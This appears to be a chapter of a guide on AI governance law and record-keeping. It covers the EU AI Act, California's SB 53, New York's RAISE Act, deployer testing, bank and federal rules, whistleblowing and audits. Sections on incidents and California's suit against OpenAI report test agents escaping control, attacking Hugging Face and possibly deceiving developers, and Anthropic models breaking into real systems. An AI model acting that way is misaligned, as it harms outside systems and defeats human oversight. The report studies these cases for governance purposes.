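The hiring company keeps decision records because its own policy requires them. The law now requires developers of the most powerful models to produce some documents.

| Law | Models it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
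| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 training operations | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 training operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier models, as in the two laws it follows | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

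Training operations are the calculations a computer performs while building a model, so their number is a rough measure of the model's size and cost.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the systemic-risk threshold. Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and document the tests. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model secure. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

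The Act does not specify who in the company should do this or how much risk is too much. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for two main documents: a framework for the whole company and a report on each model.

The framework sets out the company's risk levels, the safeguards each level requires, when the company expects to reach the next level, and who is responsible for what. It also covers whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to proceed. The company reviews it at least once a year and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.

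Of the documents these rules require, the model report is the closest to a decision record. It must explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision. The AI Office should receive it by the time the model goes on the EU market. The full report can follow up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office does not have to approve the report first, so a company can release a model on the same day it submits the report or interim version.

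### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also need a safety margin for errors in their tests.

A developer might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards before release once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If the developer's testers tend to underestimate models by up to 10 percentage points, it should treat a score of 50% as reaching the 60% threshold.

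A signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and assess it again. This is a real commitment to stop, but the company writes and applies the criteria itself. The main check is the AI Office, to which the company must justify both the criteria and its use of them. The Office can ask, for example, why a limit is 60% rather than 40%.

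### Who is responsible under the Code

The Code divides responsibility into four parts and suggests who should hold each:

- Oversight of the whole process goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or product. They manage the risks and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring go to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those parts of the business.
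- Assurance goes to internal auditors or someone similar, with help from outsiders where appropriate. They tell the board whether the process works.

This division is close to the three lines model with the board added. At the hiring company, Ana Ruiz could both run the product and own its risks, but the chief risk officer could not also manage the product team. A signatory that follows the suggested division can presume it has met this part of the Code. It may choose another division that suits its structure. Either way, it must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

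The Code requires the company to describe how it reached the release decision, but does not require a particular executive to sign it. The company would find this description awkward to write if nobody had clearly made the decision.

### Incident deadlines under the Code

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report to the AI Office |
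|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

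The attack on Hugging Face would fit the five-day category. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 19–20 July, so a report would have been due by about 25 July. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers experimental models that nobody in the EU could buy.

### What signing the Code changes

The duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. A signatory can show that it complies by following the Code, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether it does. A developer that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

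Signing therefore makes compliance more predictable but gives no immunity. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates was above $500 million in the previous year.

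The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must result from a model helping with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A biased hiring model falls well outside this definition.

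*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, incident response and internal governance. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

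Developers must produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the time they deploy it. Smaller frontier developers need only include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use needs no transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and are exempt from public records requests.

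Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow enough that the attack on Hugging Face may not have required a report to the state, even though OpenAI called the attack a warning shot. The definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as stolen model weights or loss of control if someone dies or is injured. The attack did not clearly meet any of these conditions. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents' behavior qualified.

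Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. The section on fines does not mention smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them. The law also protects whistleblowers who work on these risks.

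### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's official page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists an effective date of 1 January 2027, so the Act did not yet bind any developer in early December.

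The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical safety incident. The main differences are:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten subjects. California's text leaves out those words.
- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The clock starts when they determine that one has occurred, or have enough facts to reasonably believe so. A company cannot gain time by putting off its formal conclusion.
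- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It lists the company's major owners and three contacts for questions from the government.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme. It can adopt rules, and may consider requiring more reports.

The three contacts are useful to an official who needs an answer, but they need not have any power over a release. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm, so the problem of many hands could still arise in any later lawsuit.

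Illinois followed in July 2026. Its act is the first of the three state laws to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

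### Has federal law displaced the state rules?

It had not done so by mid-November 2026. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can direct government lawyers to sue, but it cannot repeal a state statute.

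Congress could override the state laws, and members have drafted bills to do so. A House draft from June would override them for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A comprehensive bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

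A developer should therefore prepare for New York's January deadline. California and New York can each accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent.

### Roles, escalation, sign-off and records

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Assign oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance | Describe internal governance practices | Describe them in detail and give the state three contacts |
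| Escalation | Report serious incidents in 2 to 15 days, with risk owners managing the response | Describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. Report them in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in California, but with 72 hours instead of 15 days |
| Executive sign-off | Judge the risk acceptable before proceeding and explain how the company decided. No particular signature | Describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides. No particular signature | As in California, in detail |
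| Record-keeping | Keep model documentation for 10 years and incident records for 5 | Keep the unredacted originals of redacted documents for 5 years | As in California, and renew the disclosure statement at least every two years |

Many of the state laws' governance provisions require a company to describe what it does but set no minimum standard. One developer's framework might give an independent committee a veto over every release, while another's might let the head of product decide alone after reading the risk assessment. Both describe how the developer reviews assessments as part of the decision, so both could satisfy SB 53. Likewise, neither state requires an internal deadline for escalation or a rule on how to treat a lack of response.

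The Code sets more of a minimum. It calls for someone outside the core business to monitor the risks and requires measurable risk levels, but signatories still choose how much risk to accept. None of these rules requires a company to preserve a tester's objection in the tester's own words or to name the person who overruled it.

### Do fines encourage vaguer promises?

California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Supporters see this as a way to enforce voluntary promises. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and notes that it holds developers to their safety commitments. A company that had promised to test every model before internal use, for example, could no longer quietly skip the test when a deadline was close.

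The objection is that developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks but not for writing weak ones. Suppose developer A promises to finish its biology tests 30 days before every release, and developer B promises to test "as appropriate". Each releases a model after ten days of testing. A has broken its framework and could face a fine, while B probably has not, although both gave the public the same protection. A then has a reason to adopt B's wording in the next edition of its framework. SB 53 strengthens that incentive because it excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for breaking a framework, where good faith might only reduce the fine.

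Specific wording can attract complaints. In early 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Outsiders would find it much harder to accuse a company of this if it had promised almost nothing.

The fine is probably too small to make developers write cautiously. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the leading developers earn many times more. A lawsuit that exposes internal emails would be a stronger reason for caution. The laws also make it easier to see when a developer weakens its framework, because it has to publish each material change with a justification. New York also requires detail, which gives its attorney general grounds to object to an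 empty framework.

It is hard to find evidence that the fines have already led developers to weaken their promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, including competition and ambiguous tests. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave frameworks in 2025 suggest that the frameworks were already vague before the law applied.

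The incentive still exists, but legislators could remove much of it by requiring every framework to include specifics such as a measurable threshold for each severe risk, the post that makes the release decision, and a deadline for escalating a result above the threshold. Developer B could then no longer avoid the fine by writing "as appropriate". For promises beyond that minimum, the state could waive the fine if the company promptly reported its own breach, so that developers were not worse off for promising more.

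### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled customers and the public about its precautions.

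The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances (conditions that harm the public at large), but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. But the choice shows that a developer's safety promises can create legal risk even without a special AI statute. Deleting a promise from a framework does little to reduce that risk if the company has made the same promise to customers.

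On safeguards, the complaint makes several allegations:

- OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections from models while it trains and experiments with them.
- It assured the public that these tests took place under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- It "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.
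- It admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Removing protections is normal in such tests, but it makes containment and monitoring more important. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of the incidents and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

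The complaint blames an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development above safety. It names no executive as a defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for people or organizations that the state may identify later. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta told reporters "OpenAI is responsible" and would not let anyone blame the machines instead. His statement rejects the excuse that the agents acted alone, but it doesn't identify who inside OpenAI decided on 27 June that the test could continue. A dated decision record would help the court find out.

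The state wants civil penalties and a court order to end the allegedly dangerous practices. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, Barmann reports. Pusateri also said the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which the complaint contradicts. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

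Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. That may matter to a judge deciding what precautions were reasonable. It is a weaker defense against the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions, because that charge depends on what the company told people and what its staff were doing.

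## Organizations that deploy a model built by someone else

The laws on frontier models mostly apply to the companies that build them. Most organizations that use a language model buy access to one or download it, but they are still responsible for how it affects their customers, staff or claimants. A benefits office whose assistant gives the wrong deadline for an appeal can't send the claimant to the developer for a remedy.

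A deployer usually cannot see the training data, so it can't check whether the model learned from outdated benefit rules. The supplier may change the model at any time, and it ran its tests for its own purposes, such as comparing the model with competing models or checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### What a supplier's test results can establish

| Published result | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
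|---|---|---|
| High score on a general knowledge test | The model is strong enough to be worth testing | Whether it knows this year's benefit rules |
| Few harmful answers to hostile users | The model usually refuses dangerous requests | Whether it misinforms ordinary claimants |
| Little reliance on stereotypes in English | The developer looked for one kind of bias | Whether Spanish speakers get equally accurate answers |
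| Resistance to instructions hidden in web pages | The developer's own setup is hard to trick | Whether the office's setup, with its own documents and tools, is too |

Published results are most useful for ruling models out. They also cover dangers that a benefits office could not test for, such as help with biological weapons. But they can't show that a model suits a particular use.

A deployer can test a model without seeing its code or data. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires federal agencies without this access to test the model another way, for example by sending it questions and observing the answers, or by giving test data to the supplier and getting the results back. Sending questions is usually better, because a supplier that receives the test data could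 train the next version on it. OMB advises agencies to make sure that suppliers don't do this.

### What a deployer should write down

A deployer can put most of what it needs into six short documents. The entries below are for an invented federal benefits office.

| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inventory of uses | Use 7: answers claimants' questions on our website. Purchased model, version 4.1. Owner: Tomas Lind, deputy director for benefits. |
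| Risk tier | High, because a wrong answer can cost a claimant money or the right to appeal. |
| Our own test | 1,200 questions from last year's calls and letters, half of them in Spanish. Two caseworkers grade every answer. |
| Supplier terms | 30 days' notice of a new version and 72 hours' notice of an incident. |
| Retest triggers | A new version, new instructions, a change in benefit rules, a new language or a failed daily check. |
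| Off switch | Grace Obi, service manager, or her deputy can switch off the assistant at any hour without asking. |

The inventory should list uses as well as models and give each use its own tier, because the same model might draft internal emails, answer claimants and flag suspected fraud. The OCC, which supervises national banks, suggests basing the tier on what could go wrong, how much the system can do by itself and how closely people watch it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

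A deployer drafting supplier terms can borrow from a contract clause that the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, introduced in October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model notably more biased, less restrained or less truthful. The government can run its own tests and suspend use at any time. Alston & Bird describe a proposed version that also required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. The June draft gave contractors 72 hours to report incidents affecting government data, according to Venable (2026).

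The weak point in such terms is that the supplier decides whether a change is "material", often without knowing what the customer uses the model for. A small buyer may be unable to negotiate any of these terms, but it can choose a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed version, or run a downloaded model that changes only when the buyer replaces it.

Retest triggers have a similar problem. OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change to the system or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because an agency often can't tell whether an old test has become misleading until it runs a new one. The benefits office therefore uses triggers that anyone can recognize, such as a new version number.

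### A benefits office and a supplier's update

The office expects its assistant to answer about 2,000 questions a month. The assistant cannot open case files or decide claims, so a manager proposes a medium tier. Lind chooses the high tier because people may never apply if the assistant wrongly tells them they are ineligible, and no caseworker would see the mistake.

To set a limit, the office checks 1,000 old answers from its phone staff. It finds 15 that could have made the claimant lose money or miss a deadline, a rate of 1.5%. Lind wants the assistant to do better and sets a limit of 1% on the upper bound of the 95% interval. In March the assistant makes 4 such errors in 1,200 answers. That is a rate of 0.3% with an upper bound of 0.9%, so it passes.

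An analyst who had no part in the project reviews the test and notes that only 60 of the questions concern appeals. On 6 April Lind approves the assistant for six months. In response to the analyst, he includes 25 questions about appeals in the set of 100 that the office will run every morning.

On 8 June the supplier adjusts the model to give shorter answers. It considers the change minor, so it keeps the version number and doesn't tell its customers. The model's score on a general knowledge test rises slightly, but the next morning 6 of the 25 answers about appeals leave out the 30-day deadline. At 7:40 Obi replaces the assistant with a page that gives the office's phone number. That day, staff call all nine claimants who had asked about appeals since the change.

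The 25 extra questions were decisive because the office would have expected only about one serious error in a random sample of 100, and a single error is easy to dismiss as bad luck.

In the full retest, the assistant makes 15 errors in 1,200 answers, 13 of them about appeals. Its error rate is 1.25%, with an upper bound of 2.1%, so it fails. The rate is lower than the phone staff's 1.5%, but that is a weak argument for restoring the assistant because its errors are concentrated where they do the most harm. A claimant who misses the deadline may lose the right to appeal.

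The supplier no longer offers the old behavior. The office therefore instructs the model to state the deadline in every answer about appeals, and tests it on 1,200 new questions, 200 of them about appeals. Lind then records his decision:

> On 26 June I approved the return of the assistant with new instructions. The supplier's change of 8 June had raised serious errors from 0.3% to 1.25%. With the new instructions, the assistant made 3 errors in 1,200 answers (upper bound 0.7%; our limit is 1%). The reviewer objects that the supplier could make another unannounced change. I accept that risk until 30 September, because the daily check caught the last change within a day. If the supplier has not agreed by then to announce every change that could alter answers, we will switch off the assistant and look for a model that we can run ourselves. Tomas Lind

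### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

A real federal office would also have to decide whether its assistant is "high-impact" under the memorandum, which OMB issued in April 2025 to replace Biden administration rules. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions in certain listed areas, including federal benefits applications and job applicant screening. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

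Much depends on the words "principal basis". The benefits office could argue that its assistant only gives information and makes no decisions. The government's personnel agency took a similar view of hiring in August 2026, advising that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That view is easy to accept for a tool that checks forms for missing pages, but harder to accept for one that determines whose application a recruiter reads first.

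Agencies must test a high-impact use before deployment and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers:

- The purpose of the system and its expected benefit compared with the existing process.
- The quality of the data and whether the model is suitable.
- Possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- Costs, and a schedule for reassessment.
- Comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the system.
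- The signature of the person who accepts the risk, who must receive the reviewer's comments.

Unlike the rules for frontier developers, OMB's rules require a signature, which makes the assessment similar to a decision record. But they do not require the signer to respond to the reviewer, so an official could ignore a warning, sign, and still comply.

After deployment, agencies must monitor the system, train its operators, ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal. These duties require staff, and an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency in that position should reassess the risk without counting human review as a safeguard.

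OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. Agencies must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, with two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if they find in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary unless the law or government-wide policy prevents it.

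These are better conditions than many companies set, but a waiver can continue for years if the chief AI officer keeps confirming it. The officer also has conflicting duties, because OMB expects the same person to promote AI in the agency and to decide when to waive its safeguards.

The Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer even more power through a directive that took effect in September 2026. The officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and said the waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so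 OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives minimum practices. It is less clear that they would apply to waivers of a ban that exists only in the directive.

### Bank guidance after April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk, on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

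The guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from subject experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents this, good practice is to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict or closely monitor its use. Banks should validate purchased models too, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

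In other respects the guidance is less demanding. The 2011 version assigned duties to the board and senior management, while the new one recommends only clear roles and accountability. The Federal Reserve also states that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow the new version, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

It also excludes generative AI, including language models, and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's traditional credit-scoring model but not a language model that explains the decision to the customer. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the general expectations for risk management at banks still apply to the excluded tools. In April the supervisors planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

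In November the OCC partly filled the gap with its framework for examiners, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Under the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's board and senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, keep a complete inventory, and require approval at important stages. Banks may also assess each use before deployment and again after a material change.

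The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but examiners can ask about everything in it. They had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar set of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group. A bank that cannot name the owner of its chat assistant may therefore face difficult questions from examiners, even if it has broken no rule.

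### European duties on deployers

The EU AI Act puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who can receive public benefits. Under Article 26, a deployer must:

- Follow the supplier's instructions for use.
- Give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities.
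- Keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- Tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make certain decisions about them.

Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Older guides give the original date, so deployers should check the amended Act.

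An assistant that only explains benefit rules would probably not be high-risk, but one that assesses whether a particular claimant is eligible could be. If a benefits office used a general-purpose model to assess eligibility, the office could become the system's "provider" under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. It would then take on a provider's heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

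### How many organizations have a named owner?

Survey evidence on this is thin. In *The State of AI*, a global survey published in March 2025, McKinsey found that 28% of respondents at organizations using AI said their chief executive oversaw AI governance, and 17% said the board did. Respondents named two leaders on average. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 63% of the breached organizations it studied had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Breached organizations may be less careful than others, so the share among all organizations could be lower.

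Neither result shows how many AI uses have a named owner or a dated approval. A chief executive can oversee AI governance without knowing about a particular chat assistant, and a company can have a policy that nobody applies. US federal agencies may eventually provide better evidence, because OMB requires most of them to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. But it does not require them to publish the signed impact assessments, which would show who accepted each risk.

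## How to tell whether the written rules are followed

A signed impact assessment doesn't show that the signer read the reviewer's comments, that the tests took place as described, or that anyone monitored the system afterwards. There are four main ways to find out whether practice matches the paperwork.

| Check | What it can detect | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff | Pressure to soften a result, a skipped test, a rule that everyone ignores | Failures that nobody has noticed |
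| Internal review and audit | Late tests, missing records, releases without approval | Bad rules that staff follow correctly |
| Outside evaluators | Weak evidence, and differences between what a company knows and what it publishes | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Scored reviews of published documents | Vague or missing promises | Whether the company keeps its promises |

### Reports from staff

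Some breaches leave no trace in the files. If a product manager persuades a tester to leave out the 50 hardest prompts, the evaluation report may look normal, and only those two people will know.

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. Each report goes to more than one person, so no single executive can suppress it. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer also go to a board member. The board receives an update every quarter, which could help directors notice a pattern, such as three complaints from different teams about rushed tests.

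In February 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route is useful because an employee who sees something odd often isn't sure it breaks a rule, and may not want to accuse a colleague to find out.

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected breach through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

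Channels like these work only if people trust them. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, around the start of October 2026. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

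The three fired OpenAI safety researchers have warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues, according to Dent (2026) in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues can't see the evidence and have to guess what is allowed. A company can reduce the guesswork by listing which outsiders staff may speak to and what kinds of documents they may show them.

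Employees cannot report a failure that nobody has noticed, even through a channel they trust. For example, Anthropic had not noticed the eleven-month gap in its filters against biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What whistleblower law adds

California's SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate.

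Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the billing team who learns of a skipped biology test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or outside researchers among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who shows a document to an outside evaluator may be taking a legal risk.

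The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. SB 53 does not apply to the hiring company, which is too small and whose models are too weak, but the company could copy the law's monthly updates to people who make reports at almost no cost. People who hear nothing after making a report tend to assume that nobody read it.

### The lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2024

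A deviation log is a list of the times an organization broke its own rules. Unlike a waiver, a deviation has no prior permission.

Anthropic published something close to a deviation log in October 2024, after the first year of its policy. It described four lapses:

| Requirement | What happened | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test at least every three months | The latest tests finished three days late | The policy, which now allowed six months |
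| Test autonomy with the placeholder tasks in the policy | Testers used other tasks, and the company did not update the policy | The policy, to remove an ambiguity |
| Draw out what the model can do | Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts | Its practice, by tracking such gaps |
| Leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale | Tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin | The policy, to acknowledge the problem |

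Few companies publish anything like this, and the entries are specific enough for outsiders to argue with. For example, a reader might accept the three-day delay but worry about the weak techniques.

The list also has weaknesses as a log. Anthropic found the lapses itself and judged that all of them posed minimal risk, but it didn't name who made that judgment. In three of the four cases, it responded by changing the policy. Each change may have been right, but if a company usually loosens or rewords the rules it breaks, its rules will end up describing what its staff already do.

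A log should therefore record who found the deviation, who judged its effect, and whether the company corrected its practice or its rule. The hiring company's log might contain this entry:

> Deviation 7 concerns the monthly comparison of live recommendations with the test results, which the operations lead must make by the 10th. The comparison for April took place on 19 May, nine days late, because the operations lead was on leave and had no deputy. An analyst found the delay on 21 May while checking the file. The gap in April was 7%, and the pilot stops at 10%, so an earlier check would not have changed anything. Helen Marsh, who does not run the monitoring, agrees that the effect was minor. We have appointed a deputy and kept the deadline.

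Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed the missing filters, which had affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web. This lapse was far more serious than a test that finished three days late, and harder to find. Anyone can spot a late test by comparing its completion date with the deadline, but the paperwork would have shown the filters as deployed in May 2025.

### Working backwards from what actually ran

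An auditor can find mistakes in the paperwork by reading it, but has to start from what actually ran to find releases that have no paperwork.

Suppose the hiring company has 15 decision records at the end of May. For each one, an auditor checks that the evaluation report exists, that the reviewer was independent and that the owner signed before the release. All 15 pass. Then the auditor asks the engineers for the server logs, which list every version that answered a real applicant, and counts 17 versions. One of the extra versions came from a change to the model's instructions that an engineer thought too small to mention. The other was an old version that someone restored during a fault and forgot to remove.

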